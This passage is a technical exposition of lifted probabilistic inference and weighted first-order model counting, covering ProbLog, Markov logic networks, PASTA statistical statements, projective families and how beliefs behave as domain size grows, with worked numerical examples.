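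Bellodi, Lamma and colleagues (2014), in *Lifted Variable Elimination for Probabilistic Logic Programming*, applied the method to ProbLog. In one example, a workshop becomes a series if it is good enough by itself, which has probability 0.1, or if anyone attends. Each feature of the workshop, such as its date or location, attracts each person with probability 0.3. Five people and two features make 11 random facts and 2,048 worlds, but the probability of a series can be computed without listing them. A given person stays away if neither feature attracts them, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. All five stay away with probability 0.49⁵ ≈ 0.028, so the workshop becomes a series with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.028 ≈ 0.975. A sixth person would change only the exponent. On three benchmarks, the running time of their system grew linearly with the number of individuals, while the times of two systems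 that ground the program, ProbLog2 and PITA, grew exponentially.

If no step applies to a whole group, lifted variable elimination falls back on grounding. To find out which models never need grounding, researchers studied a single counting problem that covers most statistical relational models.

In weighted first-order model counting, each property or relation has one weight for its true statements and another for its false ones. The weight of a world is the product of the weights of all its statements, and the weighted count of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment With Counting Quantifiers* (Kuželka, 2020) gives an example with two coins, A and B. The sentence requires each coin to show heads or tails but not both. "Heads" has weight 2 when true, and every other weight is 1.

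| A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 4 |
| heads | tails | 2 |
| tails | heads | 2 |
| tails | tails | 1 |

The weighted count for two coins is 9, and A shows heads with probability (4 + 2)/9 = 2/3. Each coin contributes a factor of 2 + 1, its weight for heads plus its weight for tails, so the count for n coins is 3^n, which we can compute without listing the worlds.

To translate a Markov logic network, we give each weighted formula a new relation that is true exactly where the formula is, with weight e^w when true and 1 when false. The weighted count is then Z, the sum over all worlds that makes these networks slow to fit. For "if x is a bird, then x flies" with weight ln 9, each individual contributes a factor of 9 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 28, so Z = 28^n for n individuals. The probability of a query is the count with the query added to the sentence, divided by the count without it.

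### Why two variables are easy

Relations are harder than coins. Suppose that some people carry a disease, some people are vulnerable to it, and some ordered pairs of people are in contact. In how many worlds does no carrier have contact with a vulnerable person? If there are k carriers and m vulnerable people, the k × m pairs between them must be without contact, and each of the other n² − km pairs can go either way. As Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, show for a sentence of this form, the number of worlds is

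sum over k and m from 0 to n of C(n, k) × C(n, m) × 2^(n² − km).

For two people, the nine terms add up to 161 of the 256 worlds. For 100 people, there are 2^10,200 worlds but only 10,201 terms, which a computer can add up quickly.

Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved between 2011 and 2014 that the computation can avoid listing every world for any sentence with at most two variables. The algorithm sorts individuals into groups by their properties. It can then handle each pair of individuals separately, because no formula involves a third, and the number of ways to fill in a pair's relations depends only on which groups the two belong to. The total is a sum over all possible group sizes. Researchers call a model domain-liftable if the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of individuals.

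Sentences that say "there is" need a further trick. For "everyone trusts someone", we give each person x a new property A(x), with weight 1 when true and −1 when false, and require A(x) to be true if x trusts anyone. If x trusts someone, A(x) must be true and the weight doesn't change. If x trusts no one, A(x) can be true or false, and the weights of the two worlds cancel. The total is (2^n − 1)^n, since each of the n people can trust any set of people except the empty one.

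Polynomial time can still be very long, because k properties can give 2^k groups. With ten properties, there are more than 10^140 ways to divide 100 people among the groups.

### What three variables can do

The rule "friends of friends are friends" needs three variables, since it means that if x is a friend of y and y is a friend of z, then x is a friend of z. Whether Ann and Cal must be friends now depends on Ben, so we can't deal with each pair separately.

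Some three-variable sentences are probably not liftable. Beame and colleagues constructed one whose worlds are records of a computer's successful runs, so counting the worlds amounts to counting those runs. This counting problem is complete for #P₁, the class of counting problems whose only input is a number, here the size of the domain. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P₁.

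Counting worlds is still easy for many sentences with three or more variables. For example, if friendship is mutual and everyone is their own friend, each world where "friends of friends are friends" holds is a way to divide people into separate circles, and a simple recurrence counts these. Kuusisto and Lutz (2018), in *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic*, sorted sentences by their opening pattern of "for every" and "there is", and found that for each pattern, counting is either easy for all the sentences or #P₁-complete for some.

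They also showed that two-variable sentences stay easy if we add one requirement of the form "for every x there is exactly one y". Kuželka extended this to any number of counting quantifiers, such as "exactly three", "at most three" or "at least three". To see why it works for "exactly one", suppose each of n people must have exactly one doctor. This is the same as requiring that everyone has at least one doctor and that there are exactly n patient–doctor pairs, because a person with two doctors would push the total above n. The first requirement can be written with two variables, and checking the second only takes counting the pairs.

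For "exactly k", Kuželka splits the relation into k relations of this kind and divides the result by (k!)^n, because each person's k partners can go into the k relations in any order. In one test, he counted the friendship networks in which everyone has exactly two friends. Of the about 35 trillion possible networks among ten people, the method counted 286,884, which matches the published value.

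### Orders, and results from 2025

A weather model must represent the order of the days. Stating that an order is transitive takes three variables, but researchers have found polynomial algorithms that treat "this relation is a linear order" as a built-in axiom. Such algorithms also exist for the axioms that a relation has no cycles or that a network is connected. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (2025) examines the case where two relations have such axioms.

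| Sentences | Example | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables | Friends of smokers smoke | polynomial |
| Two variables with counting quantifiers | Everyone has exactly two friends | polynomial |
| The same, with a linear order, its "next" relation and one more "next" relation | Rain tends to follow rain | polynomial (2025) |
| Two variables with two linear orders | People ranked by age and by income | #P₁-hard (2025) |
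| Two variables with two relations without cycles | Two separate chains of command | #P₁-hard (2025) |
| Three variables | The sentence that encodes a computer's runs | #P₁-complete |

The third row covers the forecaster whose exchangeable beliefs could not represent rain following rain. The days are no longer interchangeable in this model, but it is still liftable.

### The assumptions behind the hardness results

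Nobody has proved that the problems in #P₁ need more than polynomial time. Earlier results on the limits of lifted inference use another unproved assumption, NETIME ≠ ETIME. ETIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(cn) for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. NETIME contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in that much time.

Some sentences can be true only in domains of certain sizes. For example, a sentence requiring that everyone has exactly one partner, and is that partner's partner, can be true only if the number of people is even. A sentence's spectrum is the set of domain sizes for which it can be true. Jones and Selman proved in 1974 that the spectra are exactly the sets of numbers in NETIME, and *Domain-Liftability of Relational Marginal Polytopes* (2020) uses this theorem for its own hardness results. If every sentence were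 liftable, a program could decide whether a number N is in a sentence's spectrum by counting the worlds of size N in which the sentence is true and checking whether the count is above zero. Its running time would be polynomial in N, which is exponential in the number of digits of N, so every problem in NETIME would be in ETIME.

*Lower complexity bounds for lifted inference* (Jaeger, 2012) uses the same assumption to rule out polynomial-time algorithms for weighted formulas that contain no "for every" or "there is", even if the answers can be approximate.

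The lower limits on PASTA's running time relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which is false, but its refutation doesn't disprove these assumptions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions a consequence of the refutation. If a solution takes time T to check, a computer can search for one in slightly less than 2^T steps. For a problem in NETIME, T is itself exponential in the length of the input, so the search still takes far longer than ETIME allows.

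No one has proved either assumption as of late 2026. Proving NETIME ≠ ETIME would also prove P ≠ NP, and proving that some problems in #P₁ need more than polynomial time would show that counting solutions cannot always be done in polynomial time. Both consequences are also open problems.

Grounding a model and counting its worlds with OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm would not help in practice. Szeider calculated that the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search on any problem a computer could store.

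### Adding a percentage

Lifted counting handles a percentage as a cardinality constraint, a condition on how many statements about a relation are true. Suppose we know that four individuals are birds and want the worlds in which at least 60% fly. We give "flies" a symbol u as its weight and leave every other weight at 1. Each bird contributes 1 + u, so the count is

(1 + u)⁴ = 1 + 4u + 6u² + 4u³ + u⁴.

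The coefficient of u^k is the number of worlds in which k birds fly. At least 60% of four birds means at least three, so we add the last two coefficients and get 4 + 1 = 5 worlds. *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026) applies the same method to counting puzzles. In its example, at most two of three balls can be red, so we add the first three coefficients of (1 + u)³ and get 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 ways.

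Most counting programs accept only numbers as weights, so Kuželka runs the program several times with different values of u. With u = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the counts for the four birds are 1, 16, 81, 256 and 625. Only one polynomial of degree four or less passes through these five points, so standard algebra recovers its coefficients. A relation between pairs needs up to n² + 1 runs, which is still polynomial in n. Any liftable sentence therefore stays liftable when we add cardinality constraints.

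A cardinality constraint limits a total, as in "There are 20 friendships," while a counting quantifier can limit each individual's share of that total, as in "Everyone has two friends." *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment* (2024) notes that no simple rewriting turns one into the other. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) therefore keeps both in its language.

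If we aren't sure which individuals are birds, we need two symbols. Suppose each of four individuals is a bird with probability 0.4 and, by the ordinary rule, each bird flies with probability 0.6. An individual is then not a bird (0.6), a flying bird (0.24) or a flightless one (0.16). We mark flying birds with u and flightless ones with v:

(0.6 + 0.24u + 0.16v)⁴.

The power of u gives the number of flying birds and the power of v the number of flightless ones, so we keep the terms where flying birds make up at least 60% of the total. These are:

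- all terms without v, which add up to 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.498,
- the term with u²v, which is 12 × 0.24² × 0.16 × 0.6 ≈ 0.066,
- the term with u³v, which is 4 × 0.24³ × 0.16 ≈ 0.009.

The condition therefore holds with probability 0.573. To find the probability that individual 1 flies given the condition, we multiply each kept term by its number of flying birds, add the results and divide by 4 × 0.573, which gives 0.318.

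That number lies within PASTA's range of 0.259 to 0.4, but it comes from a different model. Discarding the worlds that break the condition also lowers the probability that individual 1 is a bird from 0.4 to 0.35, mainly because worlds without birds can't break the condition and so are never discarded. PASTA keeps this probability at 0.4 because it applies the percentage within each selection of birds. A modeller who adds a cardinality constraint to an existing model should check whether its other probabilities have changed.

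### A formula for PASTA

PASTA's lower and upper probabilities have a lifted formula of their own. Azzolini and Riguzzi (2023), in *Lifted inference for statistical statements in probabilistic answer set programming*, studied programs with a single statistical statement. They proved that if two selections both include individual 1 and have the same number of birds, they count towards the same ends of the range. With n individuals, each a bird with probability p, both ends of the range for "individual 1 flies" have the form

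sum over k from 1 to n of C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × δₖ.

Here k is the number of birds. For the lower end of the range, δₖ is 1 if individual 1 flies in every answer set with k birds, and 0 otherwise. For the upper end, δₖ is 1 if individual 1 flies in at least one such answer set, and 0 otherwise. With four individuals and p = 0.4, the terms for one to four birds are the earlier probabilities 0.0864, 0.1728, 0.1152 and 0.0256, and the formula gives the same range as before.

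Azzolini and Riguzzi's program finds each δₖ by calling an answer set solver on one typical selection. It needs 2(n − 1) calls, while the older method had to list at least 2^n answer sets. A simple minimum needs no solver calls. Individual 1 must fly exactly when the other k − 1 birds would not reach the minimum by themselves, which happens when (k − 1)/k is below the minimum. With a 60% minimum, this holds when there are one or two birds, and with an 80% minimum, when there are up to four.

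If a statement sets only a maximum, such as "at most 40% of birds fly", nothing forces individual 1 to fly, so the lower end is 0. Individual 1 can fly only if there are at least three birds, because one flying bird would be more than 40% of one or two birds. The upper end is therefore 0.1152 + 0.0256 ≈ 0.141.

### Groups with different probabilities

Suppose individuals 1, 2 and 3 are birds with probability 0.2 each, while individuals 4 and 5 are birds with probability 0.3 each. Two selections with the same number of birds can now have different probabilities, so Azzolini and Riguzzi also sum over the ways to split the birds between the two groups. Leaving out individual 1, each group has two individuals and can contain zero, one or two birds, which gives nine cases instead of 16 selections. The range for individual 1 is 0.148 to 0.2.

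The number of splits grows quickly with the number of groups, and if everyone has a different probability, there are as many splits as selections. But symbolic weights avoid listing them. The other four individuals give

(0.8 + 0.2u)² × (0.7 + 0.3u)² = 0.3136 + 0.4256u + …

With a 60% minimum, individual 1 must fly if at most one of the others is a bird, so the lower end is 0.2 × (0.3136 + 0.4256) ≈ 0.148, as before. For statements of this simple form, multiplying n such factors one after another takes only about n² steps, even if all the probabilities differ.

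Azzolini and Riguzzi also cover statements whose condition mentions a relation, such as "at least 40% of adults with a friend smoke". Suppose there are three people, each of whom is an adult with probability 0.4 and has one possible friendship, also with probability 0.4. Two selections with equal probability can now differ in how many people meet the condition, because a friendship matters only if the person is an adult. Their formula counts the people who are adults and have a friend, and it gives a range of 0.113 to 0.16 for the probability that a given person smokes. The first formula gives the same range if we treat "adult with a friend" as one fact with probability 0.16.

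This simplification fails if people can have several friends, because PASTA counts pairs. Suppose Ann has one friend and Ben has two, and all three pairs meet the condition. If Ben smokes, two of the three pairs are covered, so Ann doesn't have to smoke. If Ann instead has two friends and Ben has one, Ben covers only one of the three pairs, so Ann must smoke. The formula must therefore track how many friends each person has. For two people with two possible friendships each, it needed 11 solver calls for 24 selections.

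### How fast are the formulas?

Azzolini and Riguzzi timed their formulas on a 2.4 GHz computer with a limit of eight hours per run. With one possible friendship per person, the formulas could handle hundreds of people. Minimums of 20% and 80% took about the same time. But even for the simplest statement, the running time seemed to grow exponentially, which they suspect is because the answer set solver has to process larger and larger programs. The arithmetic test for δₖ would make that processing unnecessary.

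Running times also grew exponentially with the number of groups, most visibly with five. Their program lists every way to split the birds and then discards the impossible ones, so these times reflect that step more than the difficulty of the problem. With several possible friendships per person, the program slowed down sharply after a few dozen facts. The individuals really do differ in that case, and no shortcut as simple as multiplying polynomials is available.

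All the formulas apply only to programs with one statistical statement. Two statements about the same birds can interact, and Azzolini and Riguzzi leave that case open.

### What breaks the symmetry

Real data often describe named individuals, which can make them distinguishable. Evidence about their properties makes computation little harder. If we learn that Tweety flies and Opus doesn't, the birds fall into three groups: those known to fly, those known not to, and all the others. Niepert and Van den Broeck show that, with two-variable formulas, we can still compute the probability of any single fact in polynomial time, however much of this evidence we have.

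Evidence about relations makes the computation much harder. A full list of who is friends with whom among 100 people can give everyone a different place in the network, so that no two people are interchangeable. The computation stays efficient if the number of known friendships is fixed, but if that number is unlimited the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Giving each pair its own weight has the same effect. Beame and colleagues point out that counting the worlds in which no carrier meets a vulnerable person, which took 10,201 terms for 100 people, becomes #P-hard if every pair has its own probability of contact.

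Some relational evidence can be described in blocks. If everyone in one office is in contact with everyone in another, naming the two groups is enough to describe all those contacts. Beame and colleagues mention that lifted methods still apply when a small number of such blocks describes all the evidence.

Lifted inference therefore works best for questions about a population before the details are known, such as how likely an infection is to reach 1% of a town. It also works well for fitting Markov logic weights, because each step needs Z for the model without evidence. It helps a doctor much less when the patient's contacts are all on record, although relational models are often most useful in such cases.

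For such cases, programs usually estimate probabilities by sampling worlds. Alchemy and Tuffy, two systems for Markov logic, use an algorithm called MC-SAT. It is guaranteed to converge to the right answer only if it can sample uniformly from the worlds that satisfy a set of formulas. According to Beame and colleagues, the sampler used in practice is not guaranteed to be uniform, and in some known examples it makes the estimates highly inaccurate.

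## What happens to the beliefs when the population grows?

A weight on a count, fitted to a sample, can be badly wrong for the full population, as in Weitkämper's example of 1,000 people, 100 with a property R and 100 with a property Q. The size of the error follows from the formula, which gives everyone the same probability of Q:

P(Q) = sigmoid(w × number of people with R).

In a sample of 100 people with ten of each, the best weight w satisfies 10w = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20, so w ≈ −0.22. For all 1,000 people, it satisfies 100w ≈ −2.20, so w ≈ −0.022. If we use the sample's weight for the full population, the odds of Q become (1/9)¹⁰, about 3 in 10 billion, instead of 1/9.

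As the population grows with the same share of Rs, the probability of Q approaches 1 if the weight is positive and 0 if it is negative, whatever the weight's size. If the weight is zero, the probability stays at 1/2.

In a noisy-or model, where one cause is enough to produce the effect, the probability of the effect can only rise as the population grows. Suppose each person carries a disease with probability 0.2 and each carrier infects Ann with probability 0.1. Each other person then infects her with probability 0.02, so she escapes infection by n others with probability 0.98ⁿ. Her probability of infection is 0.18 with ten others, 0.87 with 100 and almost exactly 1 with 1,000. Smaller nonzero probabilities would only delay this rise. The model is wrong for a city because it assumes that Ann meets everyone who lives there.

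### Models that ignore the rest of the population

If Facebook gains 1,000 users in an hour, our beliefs about the 100 members of one group shouldn't change. Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, use this example to introduce projective families. A family has one distribution for each domain size. It is projective if every distribution is exchangeable and, for all m < n, the distributions for m and for n individuals assign the same probabilities to statements about the m individuals.

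The programs with one coin per bird and with a single coin for the whole species are both projective. A model in which exactly 90% of birds fly is not projective, because ten birds from a flock of 1,000 need not include exactly nine that fly. A projective family can guarantee that at least 60% of birds fly in every possible world only if all birds fly, because the only bird in a flock of one would have to fly.

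Projective families correspond to exchangeable distributions on infinite domains (*The generalised distribution semantics and projective families of distributions*, 2022). With a single property such as flying, projective families are therefore the mixtures of coins in de Finetti's theorem.

With a projective model, answering a question about three people takes the same amount of computation in a village as in a country, because a program needs to ground the model only for those three. Projectivity also helps when nobody knows the population's size, as with a person's social network.

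Learning becomes easier too. The model gives a sample of m people the same probability whether they are the whole population or part of a larger one, so we can fit it to the sample without modeling the rest of the population. We still have to draw the people at random and record all the relations among them.

Jaeger and Schulte also give a warning example, restated here with smokers. Suppose a model uses one number θ for both the probability that someone smokes and the probability that one person is a friend of another, and that in a population of 1,000, half the people smoke and nobody has friends. A sample of two people involves two facts about smoking and four about friendship (counting each person paired with themselves). On average one of the six is true, so θ = 1/6. In the whole population, 500 of 1,001,000 facts are true, so θ ≈ 0.0005. If smoking and friendship have separate numbers,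 each number has the same value for the sample and the population.

The price is a severe limit on what the models can express. Jaeger and Schulte found these conditions, each of which guarantees projectivity:

| System | Condition | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational Bayesian networks | No combination functions | The risk of a bite depends on the share of carriers |
| ProbLog | A rule's condition mentions no individual missing from its conclusion | X is ill if some Y infects X |
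| Markov logic | All statements within a formula are about exactly the same individuals | Friends of smokers smoke |

Some useful models remain. For example, the probability that two people are friends can depend on whether both, one or neither of them smokes. Even this is impossible in the Markov logic fragment, where whether Ann smokes must be independent of whether she and Ben are friends. *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* (2021) proves that every projective logic program is equivalent to one that meets the condition in the table, so the condition does not limit which projective models logic programs can express.

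Another drawback of projective families is that the average number of friends per person grows with the population, because the probability that two given people are friends is the same at every population size. If that probability is 1%, people have about ten friends in a town of 1,000 and about 10,000 in a city of a million.

### Networks that become projective

Functional lifted Bayesian networks, in which beliefs depend continuously on proportions, are usually not projective. Take the network in which a mosquito bite infects with probability 0.4 times the share of carriers, and each of n mosquitoes is a carrier with probability 0.2. Ann's probability of infection is 0.08 for every n, but the probability that Ann and Ben are both infected is

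0.16 × (0.04 + 0.16/n).

This is 0.0090 for ten mosquitoes and 0.0064 for 1,000. The limit is exactly 0.08², so the two infections become independent.

Weitkämper proves that this happens whenever every function in the network gives a probability of 0 or 1 only where all its proportions are themselves 0 or 1. As the domain grows, the probability of any statement about particular individuals then approaches its value in a projective network, where each probability depends only on the properties and relations of the individuals concerned.

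The proof takes the relations in the order given by the arrows. Relations without incoming arrows consist of independent random facts, so by the law of large numbers each proportion converges to a fixed number as the population grows. Since the function is continuous, its value also converges, and a constant can replace it. The facts at the next step are then independent given those before them, and the argument repeats.

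Whether a "there is" condition holds also becomes nearly certain as the population grows. If each other person independently has a probability of at least δ of being an infected contact of Ann's, the probability that Ann has no infected contact is at most (1 − δ)^(n−1). If the same holds for everyone, the probability that at least one of the n people has no infected contact is at most n times that. For δ = 0.02 and n = 1,000, this is less than two in a million, so "x has an infected contact" is almost certainly true of everyone.

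Without the restriction on the functions, the limiting network can give the wrong answer. Suppose each of 1,000 people gets ill with probability |F − 0.2|, where F is again the share of carriers among 1,000 mosquitoes. As the population grows, F approaches 0.2, so each person's probability of illness goes to zero. But with 1,000 mosquitoes F typically misses 0.2 by about 0.01, so around ten people fall ill. If schools close whenever anyone is ill, they close with probability about 0.93. In the limiting network nobody is ever ill, so the schools never close.

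Knowing that a limit exists is not much use to someone still learning the weights, because the population size needed to get close to the limit could depend on the weights. In the first example of this section, it does. If 10% of people have R, the probability of Q tends to 1 for weights of both 0.01 and 0.001, but in a population of 1,000 it is 0.73 for the first weight and 0.52 for the second. No single population size brings the probability close to its limit for every weight.

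With proportions, a single population size can be enough to bring the probability close to its limit for every weight in a bounded range. Suppose the function is sigmoid(wx + c), where x is the share of n independent individuals with some property. If w lies between −10 and 10, Taylor's theorem bounds the probability's distance from its limit by about 1.2/n. Weitkämper proves such uniform convergence for any smooth function whose weights stay within a bounded range. The limiting probability therefore varies continuously with the weights instead of jumping at zero.

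The limiting network makes it possible to learn from samples without a projective model. Weitkämper's method draws small random groups from a large population, finds the parameters with which the limiting network best fits them, and uses those parameters in the original network. This works only if the limit depends on the parameters. With a weight on a count, the limit depends only on the weight's sign, and with noisy-or it doesn't depend on the parameters at all.

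### On and off the threshold

Koponen proved a similar theorem for networks whose conditions compare percentages. As the domain grows, every "noncritical" condition becomes equivalent, with probability approaching 1, to one without quantifiers or percentages, so the remaining calculation doesn't involve the size of the domain. Conditions that don't mention percentages are always noncritical, and a comparison of two proportions is critical for only finitely many margins. Under the classical zero-one law, every first-order sentence becomes almost surely true or almost surely false in large random worlds. This is the special case of a network with no arrows and all probabilities 1/2. *A convergence law for continuous logic and continuous structures with finite domains* (2025) extends this kind of result to statements whose values can be anything from 0 to 1.

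The school rule illustrates what "critical" means. Schools close if at least 1% of people are ill, and each person is ill with the same probability, independently of the others. The probability of closure is:

| Probability of illness | 200 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.03 | below one in a billion | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
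| 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.995 | almost 1 | 1 |

In the first and last rows, the share of ill people settles on one side of the threshold, so the condition becomes simply false or true. In the middle row, the share settles on the threshold itself. Weitkämper makes no claim about this case, but for such a simple rule the central limit theorem implies that the number of ill people is about as likely to be above its mean as below it, so schools close half the time.

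The limit in the middle row therefore exists, but it isn't the kind of model that Koponen's theorem describes. If people fall ill in the following week with probability 0.002 when schools are closed and 0.005 when they are open, either about 0.2% or about 0.5% of a huge population will fall ill, with equal probability. People's illnesses do not become independent as the population grows, because whether schools are closed affects everyone.

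In other critical cases the probability has no limit. Suppose each person independently likes each member of the population, themselves included, with probability 1/2, and consider the statement "someone likes exactly half of the population". With 101 people this is impossible, because 101 is odd. With 100 people, each person satisfies it with probability 0.08, so the probability that at least one does is about 0.9997. As people are added one at a time, the probability keeps alternating between 0 and nearly 1.

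### Uncertainty that survives

If all the causes are independent, then away from critical thresholds the limiting network gives each proportion a single value with probability 1, because the law of large numbers applies to the proportions just as it did to the causes. For the village of 200 people, the probability that at least 1% would be ill in at least one of the next four weeks was 0.71. With the same weekly probability of 0.005 per person, it is 0.12 for 1,000 people and about one in a billion for 10,000.

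No epidemiologist would be that sure. The certainty comes from assuming that 0.005 is exactly right and that people are independent, and adding people can't correct either assumption. Health authorities want a degree of belief about a frequency, which is a Type 3 quantity, but here that degree of belief has become effectively 0 or 1.

A cause that everyone shares brings the uncertainty back. Suppose a more contagious variant is circulating with probability 0.1. Each person falls ill with probability 0.02 if it is and 0.005 if it isn't, so each person's overall probability is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0065. The table compares this model with one in which people fall ill independently with probability 0.0065.

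| Population | At least 1% ill, independent | At least 1% ill, shared variant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.10 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.10 |

The two models are hard to tell apart for populations of up to 1,000 people, but at 10,000 they differ by a factor of thousands. The limit theorems still apply because we can treat the variant's two states separately.

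The shared cause also changes what we can infer about one person from another's illness. If Ann is ill, the probability of the variant rises from 0.1 to 0.31, and Ben's probability of illness rises from 0.0065 to 0.0096, in a population of any size. In the mosquito network, the effect of Ann's infection on Ben's probability of infection fades away as the number of mosquitoes grows.

The theory of exchangeable arrays has a place for such causes. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), we can generate any infinite exchangeable table of facts about pairs from independent random numbers:

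fact about i and j = H(U, Uᵢ, Uⱼ, Uᵢⱼ).

The variables Uᵢ and Uⱼ belong to the two individuals, Uᵢⱼ belongs to the pair, and everyone shares U. Jaeger and Schulte used such arrays in 2020 to characterise all projective families, as Weitkämper reports. Because the arrays can include U, a projective model can leave frequencies uncertain. Jaeger and Schulte's earlier paper gives an extreme example, in which either every pair is linked or none is, with probability 1/2 each. In a model without U, the frequencies are certain because its author left U out.

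We can't estimate the 0.1 from one epidemic, however many people we sample. The data show which variant was circulating, but we need records from many epidemics to estimate how often the contagious one appears.

### Scaling the weights in Markov logic

In Markov logic, every formula influences all the statements in it, so a proof can't follow the arrows. Take the formula "if there is an outbreak, then x is ill" with weight ln 9. Summing over who is ill gives odds of an outbreak of (10/18)ⁿ for n villagers. The probability of an outbreak is 0.36 with one villager and 0.003 with ten. It falls only because each extra villager is another chance to violate the formula. As it approaches 0, so does the formula's effect on each villager, and each villager's probability of illness goes to 1/2 for every positive weight. Weitkämper proved this for formulas of this form.

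Domain-size aware networks divide the weight by n, so the odds of an outbreak approach e^(−w/2) instead of 0 as the population grows. For w = ln 9, the probability of an outbreak approaches 1/4. But the probability of illness still approaches 1/2, because dividing the weight also shrinks the formula's effect on each villager.

Changing the weights cannot always make models of two population sizes agree. This example adapts an argument from Jaeger and Schulte. Suppose the formula "x is sociable and x knows y" has weight ln 2, and we learn that neither Ann nor Ben knows the other (or, formally, themselves). If they are the whole population, Ann is sociable with probability 1/2, whatever the weight. With ten more people whom Ann might know, the odds that she is sociable are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which the two-person model cannot match with any weight.

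Scaling can nevertheless improve predictions. In *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) trained models on artificial populations of 20 to 100 people and tested them on populations of 50 to 1,000. The models were given all the friendships and the smoking habits of half the people. Scaled and ordinary weights did equally well in small populations, but in large ones accuracy dropped sharply with ordinary weights and much less with scaled weights. Accuracy also dropped sharply with adaptive Markov logic networks, an earlier method that learns from several populations how the weights should change with size.

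The test population suited scaling because each person's number of friends grew with the population, faster than real people's friendships do. The n people were divided into √n groups, with a friendship probability of 0.8 within a group and 0.1 between groups, so a person had about 17 friends among 100 people and about 120 among 1,000.

### Small changes in a weight

Unscaled weights sometimes keep their influence as the population grows. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (Koponen, 2025) studies networks with a single property, such as flying, and formulas without "for every" or "there is". In a large flock, the proportion of birds that fly is almost certainly close to one of finitely many numbers, which the formulas and weights determine.

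In one example, each ordered pair with exactly one flying bird multiplies a world's weight by 4, and each pair with none multiplies it by 2. If a share α of n birds flies, the weight of the world is 2 to the power n² × f(α), with

f(α) = 4α(1 − α) + (1 − α)².

This function is highest at α = 1/3. There are only 2ⁿ worlds, too few to offset a factor that grows like 2^(n²), so the share of birds that fly approaches one third as the population grows. The number of worlds with each share, which alone determined the result under random worlds, hardly matters here. In a flock of six, the probability that exactly two birds fly is 0.82.

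Another of Koponen's networks doubles a world's weight for every ordered pair of birds that both fly or both don't. With five birds, the probability that all fly or none do is already 0.98. As the number of birds grows, the probability that all fly approaches 1/2, as does the probability that none do. These beliefs are like agent B's, and no lifted Bayesian network whose only relation is "flies" can approximate them, because it must treat the birds as independent. Adding a relation for the species would remove this limitation.

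This network is sensitive to its weights. Suppose each pair in which both birds fly contributes a factor of 2^1.001 instead of 2. The world where all birds fly then becomes 2^(0.001n²) times as probable as the world where none do. That ratio is 1.07 for ten birds and 1,024 for 100. A change too small to notice in the training data raises the limiting probability that all birds fly from 1/2 to 1.

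Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, show how far this goes. Their networks have one property and one relation, and every formula links two individuals. With the formulas fixed, weight changes smaller than any chosen amount can move a network between three kinds of behaviour:

- every first-order sentence has limiting probability 0 or 1,
- every sentence has a limit, but some limits lie in between,
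- some sentence has no limit.

A quick inspection of the network shows which kind it is. Before this work, nobody had proved or refuted such a convergence law for any Markov logic network, and Tousinejad and Koponen doubt that a reasonably simple general theory exists.

If the weights are divided by n, these networks always show the first kind of behaviour, whatever the weights. Tousinejad and Koponen conclude that scaling makes the limit simple but the weights unimportant. That is true for first-order sentences, but these contain no percentages, which the weights can still affect. In the network with the formula "x smokes and y smokes" and weight ln 2, everyone smokes in the limit. With weight (ln 2)/n, the worlds in which a share α of people smoke have a total weight of roughly e to the power n × (α² ln 2 + H(α)), where H(α) is the entropy of the shares α and 1 − α. The exponent is highest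 at α ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.5 for a weight of zero, so the scaled weight still determines how many people smoke.
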